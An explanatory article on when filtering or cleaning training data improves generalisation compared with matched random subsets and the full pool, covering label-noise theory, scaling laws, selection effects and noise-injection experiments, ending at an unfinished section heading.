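# Filtered training data against random subsets of equal size: when data cleaning improves generalisation

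## What is being compared: filtered data, random subsets and the full pool

Data filtering means discarding part of a dataset before training a machine-learning model on the rest. People filter data because it varies in quality. Web pages contain spam, annotators assign wrong labels, and instruments record noise. But filtering also leaves fewer examples to learn from, and whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the model trained on filtered data is compared with. Researchers who report that filtering "helps" often have different comparisons in mind.

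The pool is all the data available before filtering. A filter usually uses a hand-written rule, a classifier or another model to give each example a numerical quality score, then keeps the examples that score above some threshold. The share it keeps is the retention rate. Filtering does not change the examples it keeps. Cleaning means removing or correcting examples that seem to contain errors, so correcting a wrong label is cleaning but not filtering. Pruning means filtering a dataset that somebody has already curated, usually by how hard or informative each example is.

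### Training, testing, noise and scale

In supervised learning, each example pairs an input with a label, such as a photograph with the word "dog". The learning algorithm uses the training set to adjust the model's parameters. Researchers keep the test set out of training, and the model's score on it estimates generalisation, which Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines as the ability to predict correctly on new data. Researchers often hold out a validation set as well, for choosing settings such as a filter's threshold. A team that picks the threshold by test score no longer has an untouched test set.

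An epoch is one full pass over the training set. Training updates the parameters once per batch, so in Google's example, 1,000 examples in batches of 50 give 20 updates per epoch. At a fixed batch size, a smaller dataset therefore gives fewer updates per epoch, which causes much confusion in filtering studies.

Label noise means wrong labels, and the noise rate is the share of labels that are wrong. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, distinguish three types by what the chance of an error depends on:

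- Symmetric noise flips every label with the same probability and spreads the errors evenly over the other classes. With ten classes and a flip probability of 18%, each wrong class receives 2% of the dogs.
- Class-dependent noise varies with the true class but not with the particular example. Dogs may become cats far more often than they become trucks.
- Instance-dependent noise varies with the example too. A blurred dog is likelier to carry a wrong label than a sharp one.

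Instance-dependent noise is hard to filter accurately. Using a difficulty score to filter examples will remove many wrong labels, but also correctly labelled examples that are unusual, such as photographs of atypical dogs.

A scaling law is an empirical regularity in which error falls as a power of the amount of data, roughly

$$\text{error} \approx c\,P^{-\nu}$$

where $P$ is the number of training examples, $c$ a constant and $\nu$ an exponent, usually well below 1. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, give a sense of how slow this is: going from 3% error to 2% might take ten times the data, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.18. The law in dataset size holds only if the model is large enough, and the exponent is not universal. It can change with how one preprocesses the data, according to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*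 (2026).

### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

In an example with invented numbers, a filter keeps 200,000 images from a pool of 1,000,000 labelled images. A team trains three models with the same architecture: one on the filtered images, one on a matched random subset (200,000 images drawn at random from the same pool), and one on the whole pool. Each model processes 1,000,000 images in training, counting repeats.

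| Training set | Distinct images | Passes over the set | Test accuracy (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 200,000 | 5 | 74% |
| Matched random subset | 200,000 | 5 | 70% |
| Full pool | 1,000,000 | 1 | 75% |

Comparing the filtered set with a random subset of the same size shows whether selection helps. Training on the filtered set gives 74 points, and training on the random subset gives 70. Both sets come from the same pool, so the only systematic difference between them is which images the filter chose. Filtering therefore works in the sense that it beats random selection by four points.

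The random subset matched in size to the filtered set scores 70, and the full pool scores 75. Neither is filtered, so the five-point gain comes from the additional 800,000 unselected images.

Should the team throw the rest away? Compare filtered with the full pool, 74 against 75. It should not, at least if accuracy is all it cares about. The arithmetic ties the three together:

$$\underbrace{74-75}_{\text{filtered vs full}} = \underbrace{(74-70)}_{\text{gain from selection}} - \underbrace{(75-70)}_{\text{loss from having less data}}$$

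The filtered subset scores 74 and the random subset 70, so the quality score does find better images. A paper that reports only these two results leaves out that deleting the other 800,000 images makes the model worse, since the full pool scores 75. Comparing only the filtered subset with the full pool misses that filtering recovers four of the five points lost by shrinking the set.

A random subset is a smaller sample of the same data, so if the scaling law holds, keeping a fraction $r$ of the pool at random multiplies the error by $r^{-\nu}$. To match the full pool, a filter has to cut the random subset's error by the same factor. Sorscher and colleagues quote exponents of about 0.095 for a large language model and 0.35 to 0.48 for machine translation. Keeping a fifth of the data at random would therefore raise the loss by about 17% for the language model and by roughly 75% to 115% for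 translation, so a filter that keeps a fifth has to improve on the random subset much more in translation to match the full pool.

A filtered subset can score well above a random one without improving on the full pool. *Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026) reports a text-classification experiment in which removing 256 random examples lowered macro-F1 (an accuracy-like score from 0 to 1, averaged over classes) by 0.0593 relative to training on everything. Removing examples chosen by Dataset Cartography, which looks at how a model's predictions on each example change during training, gave a score 0.0590 higher than random removal did, but still 0.0003 below the score from the full pool.

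The performance lost by training on less data can also be close to zero. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a fine-tuning experiment, meaning further training of an existing model. The average score was 69.5 with all 62,562 rows as training data, 69.0 with a random quarter of them, and 69.5 with the quarter that had the highest quality scores. Because the random quarter did almost as well as the full pool, a filter had almost no lost performance to recover. A filter could in principle still beat both by removing harmful data, but this one only matched the full pool.

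### Equal size is not equal training

Models trained on the same number of distinct examples can still get different amounts of training. The training budget is the number of examples or tokens (the word fragments that language models process) a model is trained on, counting repeats. In the invented example, the team fixed the budget at 1,000,000 images, so training used each image in the small sets five times and each image in the full pool once. With batches of 100, every model received 10,000 updates.

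If the team had instead trained for one epoch on each set, the small sets would have given 2,000 updates and the full pool 10,000. The full pool's lead would then have reflected both more distinct images and five times as much training, with no way to separate their effects. Training for five epochs on each set has the same problem and takes more compute, since the full-pool run then processes 5,000,000 images.

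Researchers fix either the number of epochs or the number of updates, and some papers use both conventions. Sorscher and colleagues gave every ImageNet model the same number of updates, whatever the size of the pruned set. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, two collections of small images, they trained for 200 epochs on each pruned set, so a set half as large got half the updates. Fixed epochs are suitable when training on less data is meant to reduce compute, and fixed updates are suitable when the amount of compute is set in advance. In *DataComp*, a benchmark for filtering image-text data, Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) object to comparing only datasets of equal size and fix the number of samples processed instead. When model size also varies, researchers measure compute in FLOPs, the arithmetic operations in training, which are commonly approximated as six times the number of training tokens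 times the number of parameters.

How far the comparisons differ also depends on the budget. Suppose the team can process only 200,000 images. A run on the full pool, in shuffled order, then stops a fifth of the way through. The images it has used are a random subset of the same size as the filtered set, so any filter that beats the random subset also beats the pool. With a larger budget, the full-pool run moves on to new images while the filtered run repeats old ones, and each repeat tends to teach the model less than the one before. The crossing point is the budget at which the unfiltered pool overtakes the filtered set. In the invented example, it lies between 200,000 and 1,000,000 images, assuming that the filter already beats random choice after a single pass.

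A report that filtering beat the full pool is incomplete without the compute budget, because the best amount of data to keep can depend on that budget. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) describes a choice between two ways to use enough compute for six passes over one slice of the data: six passes over the best slice, or two passes over each of the best three.

A comparison can also leave the compute budget open. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, define the value of a dataset as the lowest loss that can be reached by training on it, with any model size and any number of steps. This definition suits a laboratory with plenty of compute but too little text, and is less useful to someone with limited compute.

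Language-model studies do better to match the filtered set and the random subset by tokens than by documents, because a filter that favours long documents can keep far more tokens than a random subset with the same number of documents. Identical training settings can also put one side at a disadvantage. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025), a filtered set repeated several times clearly beat a larger, more loosely filtered one at the largest training budget tested, but this required adjusting the weight decay (a penalty on large parameter values) to the number of repeats.

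### The selection effect, and which test set to measure it on

A single pair of training runs proves little, because training is partly random. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices, such as the initial parameters and the order of the examples, and the matched random subset is itself one draw among many. So researchers repeat the experiment with several seeds and average. Yu, Liu and Cai (2026), in *Does High Signal-to-Noise Ratio Identify Better Training Data for Seismic Deep Learning?*, write the effect of selection over $K$ seeds as

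$$\Delta_{\text{broad}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[\,U\big(f_{S^{(k)}},T\big)-U\big(f_{R^{(k)}},T\big)\Big]$$

For seed $k$, $S^{(k)}$ is the filtered training set and $R^{(k)}$ is a random set of the same size from the same pool. The symbol $f$ stands for the model trained on the set in its subscript, $T$ is the unfiltered test set, and $U$ is any score for which higher is better, such as accuracy or the negative of an error.

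In invented runs for the image example, three seeds give 74.3, 73.6 and 74.1 for the filtered set, and 70.4, 69.5 and 70.1 for the random one. The differences are 3.9, 4.1 and 4.0, so the mean effect is 4.0 points. Differences of 12, 1 and −1 would have the same mean but deserve much less trust, which is a reason to print the individual runs next to the mean.

The same study defines a second quantity, $\Delta_{\text{selected}}$, with the same formula except that $T_\tau$ replaces $T$. $T_\tau$ contains only the test examples that pass the same filter at the same threshold $\tau$. A gain on $T_\tau$ alone is weak evidence that filtering improved the model. The same filter selects the training set and $T_\tau$, so the model has had extra training on the kind of example it is tested on. Its performance on the examples the filter rejects could have fallen without affecting the result, because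 $T_\tau$ contains none of them.

For accuracy, which is a plain average over test examples, the relation is exact. If a share $p$ of the test set passes the filter, then

$$\Delta_{\text{broad}} = p\,\Delta_{\text{selected}} + (1-p)\,\Delta_{\text{rejected}}$$

where $\Delta_{\text{rejected}}$ is the same difference on the test examples that fail the filter. Take another invented filter, one that a fifth of the test images pass. On those images the filtered model scores 90% and the random-subset model 80%. On the remaining four fifths the filtered model scores 60% and the random-subset model 64%. The selected test shows a gain of ten points. Over the whole test set the filtered model scores 66.0% and the random-subset model 67.2%, so filtering has made the model worse.

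A cruder version of the error is to test the model trained on filtered data with a filtered test set and the other model with an unfiltered one. Examples that pass a quality filter are often easier, so filtering the test set tends to raise any model's score, whatever data it trained on.

The selected test is still useful in some cases. If an app rejects blurred photographs before they reach the classifier, accuracy on sharp photographs is what matters, so $\Delta_{\text{selected}}$ is the right measure. The unfiltered test set can also mislead, because wrong labels cause some correct predictions to be scored as mistakes, which makes the difference between the models harder to detect. Correcting the test labels solves this problem while keeping the hard examples.

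## What theory says about when fewer, cleaner examples suffice

Whether removing wrong labels helps depends on how much a model can learn from a noisy example compared with a clean one. Learning theory has had an answer since the 1980s for labels that flip at random.

### What random flips cost

Take a problem with two classes and symmetric label noise at rate $\eta$. Dana Angluin and Philip Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, studied a learner that has a finite list of $N$ candidate rules, one of them the true rule, and picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest training labels. They proved that the chosen rule has error at most $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if the number of examples $m$ satisfies

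$$m \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2(1-2\eta)^2}\,\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

Compared with clean labels, the requirement grows by a factor of $1/(1-2\eta)^2$. To see where the factor comes from, compare the true rule with a rule that is wrong on a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs. The true rule disagrees with a training label only when the label has flipped, which happens with probability $\eta$. The bad rule disagrees with probability

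$$\eta(1-\varepsilon) + (1-\eta)\varepsilon = \eta + \varepsilon(1-2\eta)$$

Suppose two classifiers disagree with clean binary labels at rates that differ by $\varepsilon$. Randomly flipping each label with probability $\eta$ shrinks the difference to $\varepsilon(1-2\eta)$, and the number of samples needed to tell the two rates apart grows with one over the square of the difference.

At $\eta = 0.2$ the factor $(1-2\eta)^2$ is $0.6^2 = 0.36$, so 10,000 noisy labels are worth about 3,600 clean ones. The table applies the same conversion to several training sets from that pool. The last two filters are hypothetical. One removes half of the 2,000 wrong labels and 800 of the 8,000 correct ones. The other keeps only 2,000 examples, all correctly labelled.

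| Training set | Examples | Wrong labels | Worth in clean examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 10,000 | 20% | 3,600 |
| Matched random subset | 8,000 | 20% | 2,880 |
| Perfect removal of wrong labels | 8,000 | 0% | 8,000 |
| Imperfect filter | 8,200 | 12% | about 4,690 |
| Perfect but very strict filter | 2,000 | 0% | 2,000 |

Perfect removal gives 2.8 times as much effective data as a random subset of the same size and 2.2 times as much as the whole pool. Even the clumsy filter beats the pool. The strict filter easily beats 2,000 random examples, which are equivalent to 720 clean ones, but still loses to the pool. At this noise rate, a perfectly clean set has to keep more than 36% of the pool to beat the whole pool. At a noise rate of 5%, it has to keep more than 81%, and perfect removal increases effective data by only about 17%.

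Multiplying the effective data by 2.2 lowers the error by an amount that depends on the learning curve. If error falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples, as in the bound, it drops by about a third. With a scaling exponent of 0.1, close to the one quoted earlier for a large language model, it drops by about 8%.

These figures compare numbers of examples that are guaranteed to be enough, and a particular model may need far fewer. For perfectly clean labels, a sharper standard bound has $\varepsilon$ in place of $\varepsilon^2$, so the table probably understates the benefit of removing every label error.

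The bound assumes that labels are flipped at random and that the filter is unbiased, meaning that the inputs it keeps are distributed like those in the pool. These assumptions matter more than the looseness of the bound. A filter that also discards atypical dogs is biased, so the clean labels it keeps help less than the same number of clean labels on randomly chosen inputs.

### When the label source makes systematic mistakes

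Label noise can also be instance-dependent. Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, analyse a model of this situation that is simple enough to solve exactly. It has four parts:

1. Each input $x$ is a list of $d$ independent Gaussian numbers. A true labeller, represented by a vector $w_*$, assigns the class by the sign of $x^\top w_*$, that is, by which side of a flat boundary the input falls on.
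2. An imperfect label source with its own vector $w_g$ writes the training labels. Its boundary is tilted relative to the true one.
3. An imperfect filter with a third vector $w_o$ decides which examples to keep. In the simplest version it ignores the label and uses only the distance from its own boundary. A keep-hard filter retains the examples close to the boundary, and a keep-easy filter retains those far from it.
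4. The learner fits a linear classifier to the kept examples by least squares, with a ridge penalty (a penalty on the squared size of the weights).

Three cosines summarise how well the parts agree: $\rho$ for the angle between label source and truth, $\rho_*$ for filter and truth, and $\rho_g$ for filter and label source. A cosine converts directly into an error rate. Two boundaries at an angle $\theta$ disagree only on the two wedges between them, and the inputs are spread evenly in all directions, so the share of disagreement is $\theta/\pi$:

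$$\text{error of the label source} = \frac{\arccos \rho}{\pi}$$

A cosine of 0.9 means an angle of about 25.8 degrees and an error of about 14%. Even a cosine of 0.99 leaves an error of 4.5%.

The central theorem of Dohmatob and colleagues identifies which examples to keep at a fixed retention rate. It assumes that examples far outnumber dimensions, that the ridge penalty is vanishingly small and that $\rho_g$ is positive. If the label source and the filter are both close to perfect, keep-hard gives the lowest test error of any filter that selects examples only by their distance from its boundary. If the filter is close to perfect but the label source is flawed, keep-easy gives the lowest error.

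All the wrong labels lie in the wedges between the true boundary and the tilted one, so a filter that keeps easy examples, those far from the true boundary, avoids most of them. With a good label source there are no errors to avoid, and the examples near the boundary determine where it lies, since almost any sensible classifier gets the distant ones right.

The theorem compares filters at the same retention rate, so determining whether filtering beats training on the whole pool requires the model's formulas. The next table assumes unlimited data, no ridge penalty, a label source with cosine 0.9 and a filter that uses the exact true boundary.

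| Kept examples | Wrong labels among them | Error of the trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 14.4% | 14.4% |
| Random half | 14.4% | 14.4% |
| Hardest half | about 27% | 13.2% |
| Easiest half | about 2% | 4.0% |
| Every correctly labelled example | 0% | 7.2% |

Unlike random label flips, systematic labelling mistakes do not average out. A classifier trained on the whole pool copies the label source, including its 14.4% error, however large the pool is, so here training on filtered data can beat training on any quantity of unfiltered data.

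The last row is surprising. Its filter removes every wrong label and nothing else, as in the "perfect removal" of the earlier calculation, yet the trained classifier is wrong 7.2% of the time. Removing the wrong labels leaves no examples in the wedges, so the remaining labels fit the true boundary and the tilted boundary equally well. By symmetry, the learner settles halfway between them. The filter makes no mistakes, but it is heavily biased in which examples it removes, and that bias halves the gain.

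The case for filtering is weaker when data are limited. Dohmatob and colleagues simulated four regimes, crossing a perfect or poor label source with scarce or abundant data, and compared keep-hard filtering with a matched random subset at each retention rate. Keeping all the data gave the lowest error in every regime except the one with abundant data and a perfect label source, where heavy pruning did best. The poor-source result is partly due to the set-up, because the simulated filter was no closer to the truth than the label source was, and the simulations did not include keep-easy filtering.

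The simulation settings are also inconsistent. The paper sets the keep-hard filter's cosine to 0.5 with the label source and to $\rho$ with the truth. When the label source is perfect, it points the same way as the truth, so the filter cannot be 60 degrees from one and zero degrees from the other. The overall pattern is therefore more reliable than the exact curves. In a separate check of 15 settings with 200 dimensions, the formulas matched simulated errors to within 5%, and to within 1.8% on average. This is good evidence for the algebra, but it doesn't show how closely a linear classifier on Gaussian inputs resembles a neural network.

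Dohmatob and colleagues looked for the same pattern on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained an image network on some of the labelled photographs, then had it label a new training set and choose which examples to keep. Keep-easy worked better when the network was a weak label source, having learned from 160,000 photographs. Once it had learned from all 1.2 million and was a strong source, keep-hard worked better and came close to training on the human labels. They held the number of training updates constant across dataset sizes.

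The ImageNet crossover matches the theorem in direction, but the experiment does not meet the theorem's conditions. The keep-easy result assumes a nearly perfect filter, whereas the experiment used one network as both label source and filter, so a weak source came with an equally weak filter. In the linear model with unlimited data, a filter identical to the label source makes no difference, because the classifier ends up pointing in the same direction as the source whichever examples the filter keeps. The crossover therefore depends on finite data or on features of real networks that the linear model leaves out.

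The same experiment included repeated rounds in which a network trained on labels generated by its predecessor. Performance fell from round to round when the network trained on all the examples, and it held steady when each round kept only hard examples that passed a validity check. The paper also uses its theoretical model to explain the success of LIMO and s1, two very small fine-tuning sets for language models.

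### Dropping examples whose labels are correct

So far, filtering has helped by removing errors. But *Towards a statistical theory of data selection under weak supervision* (Kolossov, Montanari and Tandon, 2023) shows that training on a subset can beat training on the full sample even when selection ignores the labels. A rough "surrogate" model, trained on a small separate set, estimates how uncertain each example's label is. A rule uses these estimates to pick examples, and the final model trains on those examples with their true labels.

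The reason is easiest to see in the simplest estimation problem there is. Suppose somebody estimates a quantity by averaging 100 measurements, of which 90 have variance 1 and 10 have variance 100. The variance of the plain average is

$$\frac{90 \times 1 + 10 \times 100}{100^2} = 0.109$$

Dropping the ten bad measurements reduces the variance of the average to $1/90$, or about 0.011. A plain average gives every measurement equal weight, but these ten were noisier than the rest. None was wrong in the way a flipped label is. Dropping a single measurement from a large sample helps when its variance exceeds twice the average variance.

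Kolossov and colleagues derive the general version of this rule for models with a fixed number of parameters and a very large sample. Each example $x$ gets the score

$$Z(x) = 2\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(H(x)H^{-1}QH^{-1}GH^{-1}\big) - \mathrm{Tr}\big(G(x)H^{-1}QH^{-1}\big)$$

Here $H(x)$ measures how strongly the example constrains the parameters, and $G(x)$ measures how noisy its effect on them is. $H$ and $G$ without an argument are averages over the pool, and $Q$ converts errors in the parameters into test loss. For the averaging problem, the score reduces to twice the average variance minus the example's own variance. If some share of the pool has negative scores, the selected subset beats the full sample at some retention rate below 100%.

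Whether negative scores can occur depends on whether the model is well specified, meaning that the labels follow the kind of probability rule the model assumes. In a well-specified logistic regression, $G(x)$ equals $H(x)$, the score can never be negative, and no subset beats the full sample, though good selection still beats random selection. Kolossov and colleagues prove that when the model is misspecified, there are data distributions, for both linear and logistic regression, where a subset beats the full sample.

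Examples can be weighted instead of dropped. In the averaging example, weighting each measurement by the inverse of its variance uses all 100 and does very slightly better than discarding ten. In the general theory, too, adding data never increases error if the weights are the best possible. Training on the full sample does worse than training on a filtered one only because ordinary training gives every example the same weight.

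The experiment on real data used 34,345 images from a car's cameras, and the task was to detect whether an image contained a car. A pretrained network turned each image into 2,048 numbers, and the final model was a logistic regression on those numbers. Training on a subset that favoured uncertain examples gave better results than training on the full sample, for subsets as small as about 40% of the data. In slides for a 2024 talk on the same work, Kolossov and colleagues reported full performance after discarding 65% of the data.

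The extra images used to train the surrogate model seem too few to explain the result. The weakest surrogate had learned from only 1,472 other images, and adding those to 60% of the sample gives about 22,000 labelled images, well short of the full 34,345. A stronger surrogate did not help, and it did worse in a smaller version of the experiment.

In the experiments, preferring hard examples did not always work. At retention rates below about 30%, taking strictly the hardest images failed badly, while a softer preference for hard ones still worked. In simulations with few examples per dimension (6,870 examples in 3,000 dimensions), easy examples were better than hard ones, as Sorscher and colleagues had found for a related linear model.

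### One clean label or several noisy ones

Cleaning can shrink a dataset without removing any inputs. Suppose $m$ annotators each label every image and a curator publishes only the majority vote, replacing $m$ noisy labels per image with one much cleaner label. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) analyses what is lost by keeping only the vote.

In the basic model, all annotators share one underlying linear rule, and each label is random but more likely to be correct the farther the example is from the boundary. One learner fits a logistic regression to all the raw labels, and the other fits one to the majority votes. If the annotators behave as logistic regression assumes, the variance of the estimated boundary falls like $1/m$ with raw labels but only like $1/\sqrt{m}$ with majority votes, where $m$ is the number of annotators. With 25 annotators, these factors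 are 1/25 and 1/5, up to constants.

The majority vote loses information because it discards the margin. Nearly all $m$ annotators agree on an image far from the boundary, so the outcome of the vote is almost certain. Only images within about $1/\sqrt{m}$ of the boundary have votes that could go either way, and only those help the learner locate the boundary. The raw labels are informative over a much wider range, since an image with an 18–7 split is probably nearer the boundary than one with a 24–1 split.

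Training on majority votes also makes a model overconfident. Its fitted weights grow in proportion to $\sqrt{m}$, so its predicted probabilities reflect how often the majority vote is right and overstate how predictable a single annotator's label is.

The ranking reverses, and majority votes do better than raw labels, when the model is wrong about how annotators make mistakes. The variance with raw labels then includes a term from the mismatch that does not shrink as the number of annotators $m$ grows, whereas the variance with majority votes keeps falling like $1/\sqrt{m}$. The case for cleaning is therefore strongest when the errors cannot be modelled well, and raw labels are better when the model describes the labelling process accurately enough.

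Majority voting loses little on tasks where most examples sit near the boundary. On easy tasks, it can remove so much disagreement that a straight line separates the classes perfectly, which makes logistic regression unstable. Cheng and colleagues also tested the predictions on two real datasets and a large semi-synthetic one, where models trained on majority votes were worse calibrated and made more classification errors.

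### Is pruning only a form of regularisation?

Regularisation means any method that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely, and the ridge penalty is the standard example. Wrong labels do the most damage when a model is flexible enough to fit them. Pruning removes some of the wrong labels, while a larger penalty makes the model less able to fit them. If the two have the same effect, comparing a pruned set with a full pool trained with a poorly chosen penalty overstates the benefit of pruning.

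Cui and Lu (2026), in *Asymptotic Theory of Iterated Empirical Risk Minimization, with Applications to Active Learning*, give an example of pruning as regularisation. They train a first model on the whole noisy dataset, use it to prune that same dataset, and train a second model on the rest. Earlier theory mostly assumed that the filter had access to the ground truth or was trained on separate data. Cui and Lu's data consists of two overlapping Gaussian clusters, one per class, with 20% of the labels flipped at random. They discard every example that the first model misclassifies, and the second model is more accurate than the first.

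Discarding those examples is meant to remove flipped labels, but the clusters here overlap so much that even the best possible classifier would put about 21% of unflipped examples on the wrong side. A first model that good would discard about a third of the dataset, and only about half of the discarded examples would have flipped labels. The rest would be correctly labelled examples that the first model misclassifies. Removing those smooths the problem for the second model, much as a penalty would.

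Cui and Lu caution that their own examples and earlier theory, including the results of Sorscher, Kolossov, Dohmatob and their colleagues, show gains over the full dataset for a fixed model and a fixed penalty. Whether those gains remain once the penalty is tuned is still largely unstudied. The caveat applies to the simulations behind the Dohmatob theory, because the 15-setting check used a penalty of one millionth, which is practically none.

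On the car images, Kolossov and colleagues used a validation set to choose the penalty from seven values between 0.001 and 10, and training on selected examples still beat training on the full sample. This is direct evidence that tuning the penalty does not always erase the gain from selection, though it comes from one dataset, a coarse grid and a linear classifier.

In the Dohmatob model, tuning the ridge penalty cannot correct for systematic label mistakes. With unlimited data, the penalty shrinks the fitted weight vector without changing its direction, so a classifier trained on the whole pool has 14.4% error whatever the penalty. Training on the easiest half reduces the error to 4.0% because the filter uses the true boundary, which the pool's labels misstate and a penalty cannot recover.

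## Experiments that add wrong labels: how much noise harms a model

The theory so far mostly describes linear classifiers, which cannot fit one wrong label without changing their predictions elsewhere. Neural networks are flexible enough to fit wrong labels individually. To measure the effect on generalisation, researchers corrupt some labels in a clean dataset, train on the result and test on correct labels. They discard no data, but the accuracy lost to the wrong labels is roughly the most that a filter could recover.

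### Replacing clean labels, or diluting them

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave every training photograph in CIFAR-10 (50,000 images in ten classes) a random label, without changing the training settings. A small version of Inception, a convolutional image network, reached 100% accuracy on the training set, but its test accuracy was 9.78%, about the same as guessing. On ImageNet, training accuracy on random labels reached 95.20%. A perfect fit to the training set is therefore no evidence that its labels are correct.

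In a milder version, each CIFAR-10 label became a random class with probability $p$. The networks again fitted all the training labels, and test error rose steadily with $p$ towards 90%, the error rate of random guessing. This design both adds wrong labels and removes correct ones, and a filter can undo only the first change. At $p = 0.5$, about 25,000 labels are randomised and one in ten of these is right by chance, so about 22,500 correct labels are replaced by wrong ones.

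Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, kept the clean examples fixed and added $\alpha$ randomly labelled examples for each one, so the clean examples alone are almost exactly what a perfect filter would keep. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a four-layer convolutional network reached 91% accuracy with 100 random labels for every clean one. A perceptron, which has no hidden layers, reached about 40% on the same mixture. A 101-layer network reached 85% on CIFAR-10 at $\alpha = 10$. Accuracy fell as $\alpha$ grew, and clean labels always gave higher accuracy than the same number of noisy ones.

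These numbers may overstate how well networks tolerate wrong labels, because the experiments reused the clean images to get enough noisy examples. Each image appeared once with its true label and $\alpha$ times with random ones, and a network cannot memorise ten different labels for one image. In a control with 2,500 clean MNIST images, random labels on fresh images did the same harm. This eases the concern, but the test was small and MNIST is an easy dataset.

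The number of clean examples matters more than the number of wrong ones. To reach 90% on MNIST, the network needed about 2,000 clean labels at $\alpha = 10$ and 10,000 at $\alpha = 50$. This fivefold increase is close to the 4.6 times that the earlier $(1-2\eta)^2$ calculation implies for this dilution. Past that threshold, accuracy levels off.

Rolnick and colleagues explain this tolerance by arguing that, within a batch, the gradients from random labels roughly cancel, while those from the few correct labels all point the same way. Noise therefore acts like a reduction in batch size, and larger batches made the network more robust. When the team simulated an infinitely large batch, accuracy did not fall as $\alpha$ rose.

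### The margin between the true label and its rivals

Suppose a network cannot yet tell one dog photograph from another, so it gives them all the same prediction. The best single prediction is the mix of labels on those photographs. The network's top guess is then right as long as "dog" is the most common label in the mix. This holds when the margin, the share of true labels minus the share of the most common wrong label, is positive.

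With a noise rate $\eta$ and $K$ classes, symmetric noise leaves a margin of $(1-\eta) - \eta/(K-1)$ between the correct label's share and that of the most common wrong label. Pair-flip noise, an extreme class-dependent type in which all mislabelled examples of a class get the same wrong label, leaves $1-2\eta$. At a noise rate of 40% with ten classes, the margins are 56 points and 20 points, so the same noise rate can be much more harmful when the errors are concentrated on one wrong label.

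The margin can also be negative. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, trained a small network on MNIST after replacing every label with a randomly chosen incorrect class. Test accuracy fell to 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from guessing. Labels that are always wrong still carry information because they show what a digit is not, and the network's predictions retained information about the true class.

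| Training labels (ten classes) | Share true | Share of each wrong class | Margin | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully random, CIFAR-10 (Zhang and colleagues) | 10% | 10% | 0 | 9.8% |
| 100 random per clean label, MNIST (Rolnick and colleagues) | 10.9% | 9.9% | +1 point | 91% |
| Always a wrong class, MNIST (Baygorrea and Gomes) | 0% | 11.1% | −11 points | 0.5% |

The margin indicates which answer a network would learn with plenty of data, provided that it does not memorise individual labels. It does not indicate whether the network has enough data or whether memorising is harmful.

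### Shared patterns first, wrong labels later

Neural networks usually learn patterns shared by many examples before they fit the exceptions. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) reported this for small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and found that some forms of regularisation hinder memorisation without impairing the learning of real patterns. The usual explanation, proposed by Liu and colleagues in 2020 and summarised in *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024), is that correctly labelled examples dominate the gradient early in training. As the network learns to classify them correctly, their gradients shrink, and wrongly labelled examples contribute a growing share of the total.

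The sequence is easy to see in arithmetic, because the right answer to a mislabelled sum is known. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer, the architecture behind language models, on 40,000 four-digit additions. Of these, 5% had wrong answers, such as 3012+2473=7143, where the true sum is 5485. By step 4,000, the model gave the correct first digit for nearly 100% of the mislabelled sums, although it had never seen their correct answers. After step 5,000, it started to reproduce the wrong answers.

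At step 4,000 this model behaved as if its training labels had been corrected, because it had not yet fitted the wrong ones. Early stopping, which means halting training before the model has fitted everything, therefore acts like partial cleaning, and nobody has to identify the wrong labels. The cleaning is only partial because wrong labels disturb the updates from the first step. Stopping early also leaves unusual but correctly labelled examples unlearned, so it has the same bias as a filter that drops examples that look difficult. Methods that detect and delete wrong labels can also use the delay between fitting correct labels and fitting wrong ones.

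On image data, the second phase often lowers test accuracy. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026), in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, trained networks in seven combinations of network and image dataset, with label corruption from 0% to 100%. At intermediate levels, test accuracy rose early, peaked, and then fell as the network fitted the corrupted labels.

Test accuracy can peak before training ends, but finding the peak is harder than knowing that it exists. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on ImageNet with the original labels and no regularisation. Its accuracy was 63.16% at its best point during training and 59.80% at the end. They picked the best point by its test accuracy, so they describe the gain only as potential. They saw no such gain on CIFAR-10 with its original labels.

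Baygorrea and Gomes tested a stopping rule that needs no clean labels and halts training when the network's predictions are, on average, at their most intermediate point between evenly spread and certain. Under uniform noise of up to 40%, the rule did about as well as established ones. At 60% and above, it lost much more accuracy. Under pair-flip noise, its signal peaked within the first two epochs and other rules beat it.

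Networks do not always learn correct labels before wrong ones. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer networks on arithmetic modulo 113, where numbers wrap round to 0 after 112. The networks fitted the wrong labels slightly before the correct ones, and the same happened early in training on MNIST. In both cases, each update used the whole training set. Liu and Lu suggest that under these conditions a wrongly labelled example can influence training more than a correctly labelled one. Early stopping would then offer little protection against wrong labels.

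### When stopping early gains nothing

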